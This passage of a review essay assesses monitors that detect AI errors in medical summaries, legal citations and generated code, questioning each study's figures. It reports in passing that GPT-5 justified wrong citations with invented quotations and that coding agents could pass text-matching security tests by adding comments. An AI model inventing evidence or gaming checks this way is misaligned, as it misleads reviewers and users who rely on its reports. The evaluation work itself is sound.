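Asking both questions keeps the judge from treating every unsupported statement as false, since the database may lack the information. The judge can assess a whole answer, a sentence or a single claim.

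The classifier never consults the database. It passes the finished answer through five open models and records the probabilities that each one gives to the possible next tokens at every position. Some of its measurements concern a single model's uncertainty. Others compare two models, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln (P(x) / Q(x))

P and Q are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose one model gives "81" a probability of 0.9 and "325" a probability of 0.1, while another gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the models agreed exactly, it would be 0. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues expect models to make similar predictions for true statements and to disagree on false ones. They summarise the measurements over the whole answer and train a classifier on answers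 that the judge has labelled as fact or hallucination.

CHECK then compares the two results. When they conflict, the type of conflict can help the human expert find the cause. If the database contradicts an answer that the classifier does not flag, the models may have learned a false claim in training. If the database supports an answer that the classifier flags, the reasoning may be at fault. When the database has no relevant information, CHECK uses the classifier's verdict and sends it to a person for confirmation.

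### What CHECK's scores measure

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues report that CHECK cut Llama-3.3-70B's hallucination rate from 31% to 0.3%. They measured both rates by having the model answer 15 questions about each of 100 trials, with three different amounts of information.

| What the model saw | Fact | Hallucination | Not covered | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
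| Full trial record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| CHECK's summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The drop from 31% to 0.3% therefore measures the benefit of giving the model a good summary instead of a title, not how many errors the monitor catches. The judge also compared the answers with the same database of summaries, which gave an advantage to a model that had just read the right summary. Some of the "not covered" answers based on the full record probably gave true details that the summaries had left out.

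The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on trial answers it hadn't seen. At its working threshold, it caught 66% of the 82 hallucinated answers and missed about 28, with a precision of 79%.

Even the 0.95 should be treated with some caution, because the labels came from the judge, and automatic verifiers can be unreliable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a study of heart-disease questions, used a verifier to compare claims with guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. In the best of four set-ups, an audit confirmed only 50.6% of the verifier's flags as real hallucinations, although the verifier caught at least one in 47 of the 59 test entries that contained any. The false flags arose partly because the verifier matched claims to passages about a different clinical context, and limiting the search to relevant sections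 helped. CHECK's judge may do better, since it calls an answer a hallucination only if the database contradicts it, but a classifier trained on its verdicts will learn some of its mistakes.

Most of the facts in the training answers came from prompts that contained a summary, and most of the hallucinations came from prompts that contained only a title. The classifier may therefore partly have learned to recognise answers written with too little information. Recognising those answers would still be useful, but a hospital's model usually has plenty of information and makes subtler mistakes.

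### Does CHECK generalise across domains?

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues then applied the classifier to descriptions of 60 disorders drawn from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large catalogue of medical terms. It achieved an AUROC of 0.96, which they describe as cross-domain generalisation. The classifier did carry over from trial reports to disease descriptions, which are a different kind of text. But both are medical, so the test doesn't measure how well it works on legal text or code.

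The disorder set is also synthetic. GPT-4o wrote true paragraphs about causes, symptoms, tests and treatments, then rewrote each one to be false, following instructions to include "clear factual errors that a medical professional would recognize". A paragraph with several deliberate errors gives a monitor several chances to detect one, whereas a real answer may contain one wrong dose among twenty correct statements.

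Results for single claims suggest that this made the test easier. When Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues split the answers into individual claims, the AUROC fell to 0.90 on trials and 0.76 on disorders. They suspect that some of the drop on disorders comes from mistakes in splitting and labelling the claims, and they propose adding specialised biomedical models to the five general ones.

The paragraph-level scores also shifted between trials and disorders, which AUROC does not measure. The classifier wrongly flagged 4% of true trial answers but 21% of true disorder texts, while its recall on false texts rose from 66% to 97%. If a hospital had chosen its threshold using trials, the monitor would have flagged a much larger share of disorder texts, both true and false.

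CHECK did well on two further tests, but neither adds much evidence of transfer. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 after training on other MedQA questions. On conversations from HealthBench, where GPT-4o had again written the false answers, the trained classifiers reached accuracies of 97.7% and 98.4%. But a generic method did nearly as well on errors of this kind. Asking GPT-4o five times whether each answer contained a hallucination, and taking the most common reply, gave 96.2%.

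The risk scores did have a practical use on MedQA. Among the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, GPT-4o was right more than 96% of the time. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues had the model answer the riskiest 40% of questions twelve times each and take the majority answer, which raised its overall accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%.

CHECK therefore supports two different arguments. Its database check depends on medical evidence, while the AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.96 come from its classifier, which used medical labels but judged each answer from the predictions of general-purpose models. These results show that a statistical signal can work on medical text, but not that the database is necessary. They also leave open whether probes transfer between medical question sets or benefit from training on several sets at once.

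### Checking a summary against the patient's chart

A trial database can't tell a doctor which drugs a particular patient takes. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a monitor that compares text with the patient's own electronic record. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into statements, either whole sentences or simpler claims with one fact each.
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database.
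3. For each statement, it retrieves the most relevant facts from the record, up to 50 in the best versions.
4. A language model reads the statement and those facts, then labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed" and explains why.

In one example, a model's summary stated that doctors had intubated a 77-year-old man because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, they had intubated him for a procedure. VeriFact labelled the statement "Not Supported" and cited this discrepancy. The man did have septic shock and doctors did intubate him, so a monitor that checked only whether each event had happened would have passed the statement.

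To test the system, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients and two accounts of each hospital stay, one by the original clinician and one by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements, and the work took the group 1,618 hours. The majority label served as the correct answer unless all three disagreed, in which case other clinicians decided.

| Text by the language model | VeriFact and the final label | Two clinicians with each other |
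|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. VeriFact's figure measures agreement with a majority vote, which cancels out some individual mistakes, while the clinicians' figure compares one person with another. A fair test would compare each clinician with the majority vote of the others. The VeriFact figures also come from the best of many configurations that the researchers tried on the same data.

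The clinicians' labels are least certain for the statements that an error monitor is meant to find. Most statements in the model's summaries were true, and most of the clinicians' agreement was on those. On individual claims that at least one clinician had labelled "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. When three people split two to one, one pair in three agrees, so this figure suggests that the clinicians were seldom unanimous about an error.

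VeriFact did worse on the clinicians' own accounts. Even with the two negative labels merged, agreement on single claims was 79.2%. The doctors had talked to patients and read notes that were missing from the dataset, so they could write true things that the available record didn't support. Chung and colleagues warn that performance might fall in the same way if a doctor edits a model's draft and adds something from memory.

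The system treats the record as true, although records contain misdiagnoses and old text that staff have copied forward. It also does not check for omissions. For a new patient with few notes, it would label much of the text "Not Addressed". All the data came from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, mainly from intensive care.

VeriFact's models have no special medical training. The original version used Llama 3.1 70B, and the final study, published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, also tested judges from the Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The accompanying dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements after revisions. Like the legal checkers that Liu and colleagues tested, VeriFact is domain-specific only in the sources it uses. A hospital would still need some labelled errors to measure how well it works there.

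Ye and colleagues trained their monitor, CuraView, specifically for medicine. It links a patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates in a graph. For each sentence it checks, it retrieves the relevant part of the graph and grades the sentence on a scale from strong support to direct contradiction. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients it hadn't seen, it caught 90.9% of contradictions with a precision of 76.5%. Its F1 score was 0.831, about 50% higher than that of the same model, Qwen3-14B, before fine-tuning. Adapting the graph to medicine raised F1 by 43% compared with an unadapted graph.

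These gains are the best evidence here that medical training improves a monitor that already has the patient's record. But another part of CuraView inserted the errors in both the training and test data, so the monitor may have learned patterns specific to those inserted errors as well as the signs of real mistakes.

Precision would probably be lower in a hospital, too. At the 1.47% hallucination rate from the study by Asgari and colleagues, 10,000 sentences would contain 147 errors. A monitor that caught 90.9% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound sentences would raise about 134 correct alarms and 493 false ones. The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows that a monitor must be very accurate on sound sentences when errors are rare.

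### A general detector on biomedical claims

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) directly test the case for training monitors on medical data. They trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model that classifies text, on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a general collection of sound and hallucinated answers. It had an AUROC of 0.977 on new HaluEval examples. They then tested it, without any adaptation, on SciFact, a biomedical dataset that pairs each scientific claim with evidence for or against it. Its AUROC there was 0.515, barely better than guessing, and its accuracy and F1 score were exactly those of a detector that flags every claim.

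They tried three ways of adapting a detector with 484 labelled SciFact examples:

| Detector | AUROC on SciFact |
|---|---|
| Trained on HaluEval only | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa-v3 trained on SciFact only | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa-v3 trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT trained on SciFact | 0.808 |

PubMedBERT is a similar small model trained on biomedical papers from the start. Chundru and Biswas conclude that the text a model first learns from matters more than the labelled examples that come later.

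That is plausible when labels are scarce, as they often are in medicine, but the experiment can't confirm it. The test set had only 106 claims, about 37 of them false. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for PubMedBERT's AUROC runs from roughly 0.71 to 0.90. DeBERTa also needs a lot of data. When Chundru and Biswas trained it on 2,100 HaluEval examples, it failed even on HaluEval, with an F1 score of 0.01. Its poor result with 484 biomedical examples may be due as much to the small training set as to its lack of medical vocabulary.

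The unadapted detector's failure is also weak evidence about the generic monitors in the previous section. ChatGPT wrote the false answers in HaluEval, and the detector's F1 score on question answering fell only from 0.97 to 0.96 when the source passage was removed. It had apparently learned what ChatGPT's false answers look like, which doesn't help with claims in scientific prose. A large model asked to compare a claim with its evidence might transfer better, and so might a probe on hidden states, as the HealthBench results of Obeso and colleagues suggest.

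### Medical models and general models

Giving a detector the right evidence seems to matter more than using a model trained for medicine. *MedHallu* (2025) tested detectors on 10,000 medical questions, each paired with a hallucinated answer. When the detectors received relevant medical knowledge along with the question, general models could outperform those fine-tuned for medicine. This agrees with the results of VeriFact, which also used general models and supplied the medical information separately.

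All the models had trouble with false answers close in meaning to the true one. Letting them answer "not sure" improved their precision, which suits a clinic where a person can handle the uncertain cases.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* reports a larger gap between seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, and over 97% when it reasoned step by step, while MedGemma, Google's medical model, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

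The study tested how well these models answer questions, not how well they check answers, so it doesn't show that general models make better monitors. A model can be poor at recalling a drug dose and still notice that a summary and a chart give different doses. The groups also differed in more than medical training. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models of its time, and a fairer test would compare a general model with a medically trained copy of itself. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a medical model will be the better monitor. A hospital choosing a medical model as a monitor should also test a strong general model with the same records and guidelines.

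In the study, physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. A medical monitor that only looks up each fact separately won't catch these errors if the facts are right but the order of events is wrong.

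## The case for domain-specific monitors in law

A court's decision is itself the authority that a lawyer cites, whereas a patient's chart can be wrong about the patient. A legal citation also shows exactly where to look. "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" names the parties, then gives the volume (997), the series of law reports (F.2d), the first page of the decision (762), the page that supports the point (767), the court and the year.

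A monitor can therefore check whether the cited decision appears under that name at that place in the reports, and whether the quoted words appear on the cited page. Both checks have definite answers. Whether the decision supports the lawyer's point takes more judgement, but this can still be checked against the text of the decision. None of these checks depends on how confident the model was when it wrote the citation.

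### Five types of citation error

Liu and colleagues derived five types of error from real court filings. The examples below come from LePhantomCite, a benchmark they built by planting errors in genuine legal briefs.

| Type of error | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 |
| Mismatched case name | Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338 | Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338 |
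| Wrong page | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 |
| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" |
| Misrepresented content | Parole officials act under the D.C. Revitalization Act | Parole officials act under the Eighth Amendment |

The last type can do the most damage, because the case is real and the mistake looks like ordinary legal writing. In one Pennsylvania lawsuit, a lawyer cited a defamation decision for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words, but the decision contains no such rule.

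Checking whether a case exists will not catch errors like this one, which are common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of legal provisions by 15 models. Only 1.6% were to provisions that don't exist, while 45.2% were to real provisions that did not support the claim. A lookup would have caught about one in thirty of the wrong citations. Another model labelled the citations, but its labels for whether an answer contained a bad citation matched those of a three-person legal team 91% of the time.

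### Are fabricated citations becoming rarer?

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT's free default model and checked more than 8,000 citations in the results. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures are lower bounds because they include only citations that don't exist or have the wrong case name. The newest model tested is now a year old.

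Newer models also made checking harder by putting more citations in each document and citing more obscure cases. Other decisions had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, but the typical case in GPT-4o's as few as 105 times.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 19 October 2026 it held 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The other 939 dated from earlier years, which is more than the December total, so some of the increase apparently comes from older decisions added later. The total is not an error rate, because it also rises as more people use AI and as judges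 look harder for mistakes.

In 933 of the 2,203 cases in the database, someone cited a real authority for a point it did not support. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

### How well models judged their own legal answers

In an early study, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time when asked about real US federal cases. Demir and Canbaz (2026) note in *When Citations Mislead?* that the models also often did not reliably detect these errors.

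Liu and colleagues later rechecked some of the answers from that study, which gives a rare direct comparison between a self-signal and an external check. Models had stated the main holding of a case, the legal rule the court laid down, and the original researchers had labelled an answer as sound if two answers from the same model agreed. Liu and colleagues selected 300 answers, 115 of which had passed this test. They looked up all 300 cases in Westlaw, a paid legal database, and found that only 42 answers were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent answers were wrong.

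Two answers give only a weak measure of consistency, and the models are several generations old. Still, a lawyer who had relied on consistency here would have accepted more false holdings than true ones.

### How the LePhantomCite benchmark works

LePhantomCite contains 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are wrong in some way. Liu and colleagues made 1,000 of the texts by taking excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had access to ChatGPT, and planting errors in half of them. The other 300 are the rechecked answers about holdings.

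They planted each type of error differently:

- For a non-existent citation, they combined random numbers with the name of a series of law reports that doesn't exist.
- For a mismatched name, they replaced either the case name or the reference with one from another real case.
- For a wrong page, they chose a number between the decision's first page and the correct one.
- For a misquotation, a language model replaced one or two words with synonyms.
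- For misrepresented content, a language model rewrote the stated holding so that it was false. A second expert reviewed 40 of these changes and agreed with 95% of them.

They made the first two changes throughout a brief, so that a monitor couldn't find the error just by comparing two mentions of the same case.

The monitor is an agent, a language model that can use tools over several steps. It first lists every citation, quotation and stated holding in the text, and it keeps notes on which are correct, hallucinated or still pending. At each step it chooses one of eight actions, such as searching the web, opening a decision, searching within it, or looking up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. It then updates its notes and continues until it reaches a verdict or has taken 30 steps.

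In one test, the agent looked up "2006 WL 644442", a Westlaw reference, in CourtListener and found no match. It marked the citation as pending and searched the web, where it found another court document that cited the same case with the same reference. It then marked the citation as correct. A monitor that relied on CourtListener alone might have reported the case as fabricated.

### What the agents caught

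Liu and colleagues tested five models in this agent on 390 of the texts. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, with Opus 4.8. For three of the six systems, the table gives recall for each type of error and the overall scores.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
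| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |
| **Recall, all errors** | 84.4% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| **Precision** | 40.8% | 16.9% | 76.1% |
| **F1 score** | 55.0% | 27.0% | 68.8% |

The F1 score of 55.0% in the paper's abstract is GPT-5's, and the 68.8% in the conclusion is Claude Code's. Claude Code missed more errors, but it raised about 20 false alarms for every 100 errors in the texts, compared with about 122 for GPT-5. A busy lawyer might therefore prefer Claude Code, though a law clerk with time to check every flag might prefer GPT-5 because it catches more errors.

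The perfect scores on non-existent citations probably overstate how well these systems would do in court. A knowledgeable reader can reject "Cal. Rptr. 4th" without looking it up, because no such series exists, but language models usually invent citations to real series. Precision would also be lower in most real briefs, because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations are wrong, a larger share than in most briefs.

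The scores on misrepresented content need similar care. More than half of the examples come from the rechecked answers, 86% of which are wrong, so a monitor that flagged all of those answers would seem to do well. Five of the six systems had lower recall on wrong pages than on misrepresented content, although Liu and colleagues call misrepresented content the hardest type to detect.

Some of the apparent false alarms had flagged real mistakes. Liu and colleagues found 17 errors in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe, and corrected their labels.

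GPT-5 did much better with tools. When it judged the same texts in one step without searching, its recall was 58.2% and its precision 36.9%. The agent's recall was 26 points higher and its precision 4 points higher. Not all of this improvement comes from access to the database, because the agent could also work in many steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, did worse overall with tools. It found more errors, but its precision fell from 25.3% to 16.9% and its F1 score from 32.0% to 27.0%.

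Even GPT-5 was slow, averaging 15.3 steps on excerpts that typically contained two citations. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of its runs and often repeated searches that had already failed. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

### The limits of free legal databases

Court decisions in the United States are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. CourtListener could not find about one in ten (2,854 of 27,949) of the distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. Most of these used the private numbering systems of Westlaw and its competitor Lexis.

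A monitor with an incomplete database has to distinguish fabricated cases from real ones that the database lacks. The test texts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. Claude Code often found the decision by searching for its content instead of its reference number, but this didn't verify the number.

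Page numbers are another problem. They come from commercial publishers' printed reports, and free copies often omit them. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A monitor must also check whether a later court has overturned a decision. CourtListener doesn't record this, and lawyers normally pay for a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, is building a free one, according to Hicks.

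Commercial services can charge up to $100 for a single search, and the federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page. People without a lawyer are the least able to pay, and they account for most known cases of AI errors. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and a tribunal there has written that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

No database would catch every serious mistake in a brief. Hicks describes research in which AI-written briefs conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Finding these mistakes takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

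### When the monitor has the right text

Better access would solve only part of the problem, because a model can have the right decision and still misread it. Two benchmarks measure how often this happens by giving the model the source text.

Demir and Canbaz built PARCEL from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. It tests the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". Of its 3,396 claims, a quarter are supported by the cited decision, half contradict it, and a quarter add something it doesn't mention. Seven general models read each full decision and sorted the claims into these three groups.

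Accuracy ranged from 0.81 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.97 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because it also extracted the examples on which the claims were modelled and appears to have written the claims.

For an error monitor, the more important figure is how often it passes a false or unsupported claim. Gemini 3 Flash did this 3.5% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 19.2%. Across all seven models, 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted passed as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that it didn't mention. The models had the most trouble with claims that added a relevant precedent the court had never cited. They also sometimes failed to catch claims that attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse.

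Some of these errors came from the models' prior knowledge of the law. One decision mentions a violation of "Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a)", and the test claim described the crime as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Many models accepted the claim, which accurately describes the statute but uses words that do not appear in the decision. PARCEL counts this as a mistake, though many lawyers would also accept the claim.

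In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 model configurations on about 2,750 citations from court opinions and briefs. Each model received a passage with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gave no page. It had to decide whether the text supported the point. Verma altered the citations at three levels of difficulty.

| What Verma changed | Recall on court opinions | Recall on briefs |
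|---|---|---|
| Replaced the case with an unrelated one | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Replaced it with another case cited nearby | 74–93% | not tested |
| Changed only the page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models had the cited page here, so poor access can't explain their low recall on wrong page citations. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of these errors in court opinions and 77.0% in briefs. It caught 52.8% in LePhantomCite, which also used briefs, but where page numbers were often missing. The test sets differ, but the figures suggest that poor access causes part of the problem and errors in reading the text cause the rest.

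In one example, a brief quoted a ruling about Donald Trump's casinos, and Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified this with a quotation that doesn't appear on the page. About two-thirds of the explanations GPT-5 gave when it missed an error contained a similar invention, so a lawyer who read only the explanation would be reassured by false evidence.

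An ordinary text search would have caught many of these mistakes. In 92% of the errors that GPT-5 missed in passages with a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A monitor could run this search before calling a model, provided it allowed for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use when they shorten a quotation.

Verma tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. The models then flagged more citations, both wrong and correct. GPT-5's recall on wrong pages in court opinions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of correct citations it flagged also rose, from 11.6% to 16.9%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, false alarms tripled to 36.4%.

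Verma's results look much worse than PARCEL's mainly because the tasks differ. In PARCEL the claim is false or unsupported, while in Verma the citation gives the wrong page and the claim may still be a fair account of the case. A judge would probably consider a false holding more serious than a wrong page number. Some of Verma's altered citations may also be acceptable, since the new page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time.

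### Legal evidence and legal training

Liu and colleagues, Demir and Canbaz, and Verma didn't test any models trained specifically for law, so their results don't show whether legal training would help a monitor that already has legal sources.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on citation tasks without giving them a database to search. SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text, was the best at finding and correcting faulty citations in a paragraph, scoring 75.6 out of 100. The next best model scored 58.7, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44.9.

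But SaulLM was poor at producing citations itself. It scored 3.8 at naming the cases that a court had relied on, and no model scored above 7. Legal training may have taught it what a faulty citation looks like without teaching it the correct citations for most decisions. The comparison didn't include the general model that SaulLM was built from, so something other than legal training could explain SaulLM's advantage.

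On a related task, checking whether a cited case was the right authority, SaulLM scored 82.1. Several general models did better, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters that scored 90.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.4. The small model seems unlikely to know more law than Claude, so these scores may reflect the test's format more than legal skill.

Demir provides a cleaner test of legal training. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case blanked out, and the model must choose the missing holding from five options or answer that none of them fits. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case. Six general language models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions instead of answering that none fit.

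Demir then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 labelled questions of the same kind. This raised its AUROC for recognising questions without a correct option from 0.66 to 0.89. Before training, the model had answered "none" to most questions and wrongly rejected the correct holding 58% of the time. Training reduced these wrong rejections to 7%. But when no option was correct, the trained model chose a false holding in 38% of cases, up from 22%. An operator who wanted fewer false citations would have to set a stricter threshold.

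A second general model with no legal training can also act as a monitor. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if it matched the answer of pplx-decider, a cheap model from Perplexity that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

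None of the models in Demir's test had the text of the cited decision, so they had to infer its holding from the citing passage and from what they had retained about the case from training. Demir's results therefore can't show what legal training adds when a monitor has the source text, though the CuraView results did show this for medical training.

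## The case for domain-specific monitors in code

A monitor can run a program and check the result, which it can't do with a discharge summary or a legal brief. Programmers had automatic checks long before language models wrote code. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A static analyser reads the code without running it and looks for patterns that have caused faults before.

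Running a program's tests usually takes little computing time and requires no paid database. Many projects already have tests because developers wrote them to check each other's work. Researchers can use the same tests to label thousands of faulty programs without paying an expert to read each one.

*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that doesn't run code, but the paper still prefers running it when good tests and a reliable environment are available. Those conditions often aren't met. The program may depend on a private database, and *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) points out that each task can need its own set-up.

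### How a function can pass its tests and still be insecure

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give an example in which a user asks for a function that opens a file, but only if the file is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's path started with that text. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
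    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(full)
```

The second line works out the full path, including any ".." steps that lead back up to a parent folder.

| Requested file | Should it open? | Does it open? |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | yes | yes |
| /etc/passwd | no | no |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | no | no |
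| /safedir_old/salaries.txt | no | **yes** |
| /safedir/shortcut, a link to /etc/passwd | no | **yes** |

A developer who tested only the first three files would see three passes. The fourth file opens because "/safedir_old" also starts with "/safedir", and the fifth because the function never checks where a link leads. A static analyser would catch these faults only if somebody had written a rule for them.

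Running the function on the last two files exposes both faults, so execution can show whether the function fails once somebody has thought of the right input. It can't show that the list of inputs is complete or that the request was right. If the user had meant to share two folders, the function would be wrong even if it did exactly what the request said.

### How often working code is insecure

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions describe what the software should do and never mention security. Six leading coding agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and the security tests on only 25.1%. At least 65% of each agent's working programs were insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable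 vulnerabilities in over 70% of functionally correct code written by agents.

The rate in everyday code is probably lower, because Wu and colleagues chose places where a vulnerability had already occurred and favoured the harder ones. But an operator who relied only on functional tests would have accepted all of these programs.

The security tests needed checking too. Wu and colleagues started from a collection in which many of these tests searched the program's text instead of observing its behaviour, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding certain comments. Security experts rewrote them to attack the running program. They kept a security test only if it failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the repaired one.

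### Running tests compared with a trained judge

If a project has no suitable tests, a model can write some. *R2E-Gym* (2025) compares this approach with a monitor trained on labelled attempts to fix code. A model wrote 26 candidate fixes for each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and each monitor had to pick one fix per problem. At least one candidate was right for 64.4% of the problems.

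| How the system chose a fix | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No choice: the model made a single attempt | 34.4% |
| Existing tests plus tests written by a model | 43.7% |
| Trained judge that doesn't run the code | 42.8% |
| Both together | 51.0% |

The generated tests did barely better than the judge because, for most problems, fewer than 20% of them distinguished between the top-ranked correct and incorrect fixes. A few tests passed incorrect fixes and failed correct ones.

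Remarks such as "Great! The fix works" could mislead the judge, which read the model's account of its work as well as the fix. But removing that account lowered the share of problems solved to 37.6%, so the account also contained useful information. The combination did so much better than either monitor alone because the two made different mistakes.

### Generic uncertainty signals on code

The simplest self-signal, the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote, is a poor indicator of whether a program works. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that average confidence differed by only 0.007 to 0.012 between correct and incorrect programs on one benchmark. On a harder benchmark, CodeLlama's confidence was higher for incorrect programs (0.956) than for correct ones (0.943).

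Semantic entropy did well on trivia, but its usual form also fails on code. Bouchard and colleagues tested it on 1,711 problems with five models from OpenAI and Google. The small language model normally used to check whether two answers mean the same thing put nearly all programs into one group, even when they did different things. The researchers replaced it with a larger model, which they used to check whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

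| Language | Usual grouping by meaning | Grouping by what the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, except for one model at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL (database queries) | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

The adapted method needs no labelled errors, so it remains close to a generic monitor. Only the comparison step is specific to code.

A monitor can also run the sampled programs and group those that produce the same results, without needing to know the right output. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) takes this approach. In two of its examples, ten programs split eight to two, so both tasks had an entropy of 0.50, but the tasks differed in correctness. The paper therefore also measures how much the groups' behaviour differs.

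None of this helps when a model writes the same wrong program every time. For this reason, *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) pools programs from several models. It reports a 53.4% improvement in accuracy under a strict limit on accepting wrong programs.

### Finding the lines that need repair

A failed test tells a developer that something is wrong but often not where. Gros and Devanbu trained a probe to give each line, and each token, a probability of needing repair. They made the labels in four steps:

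1. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, each wrote programs for 1,775 problems, and the researchers ran hidden tests on the results.
2. Two stronger models tried to repair each failed program while changing as little as possible. They could see the failed tests and, where one existed, a correct solution.
3. The researchers kept the smallest repair that passed every test. If neither model found one, they used the known correct solution.
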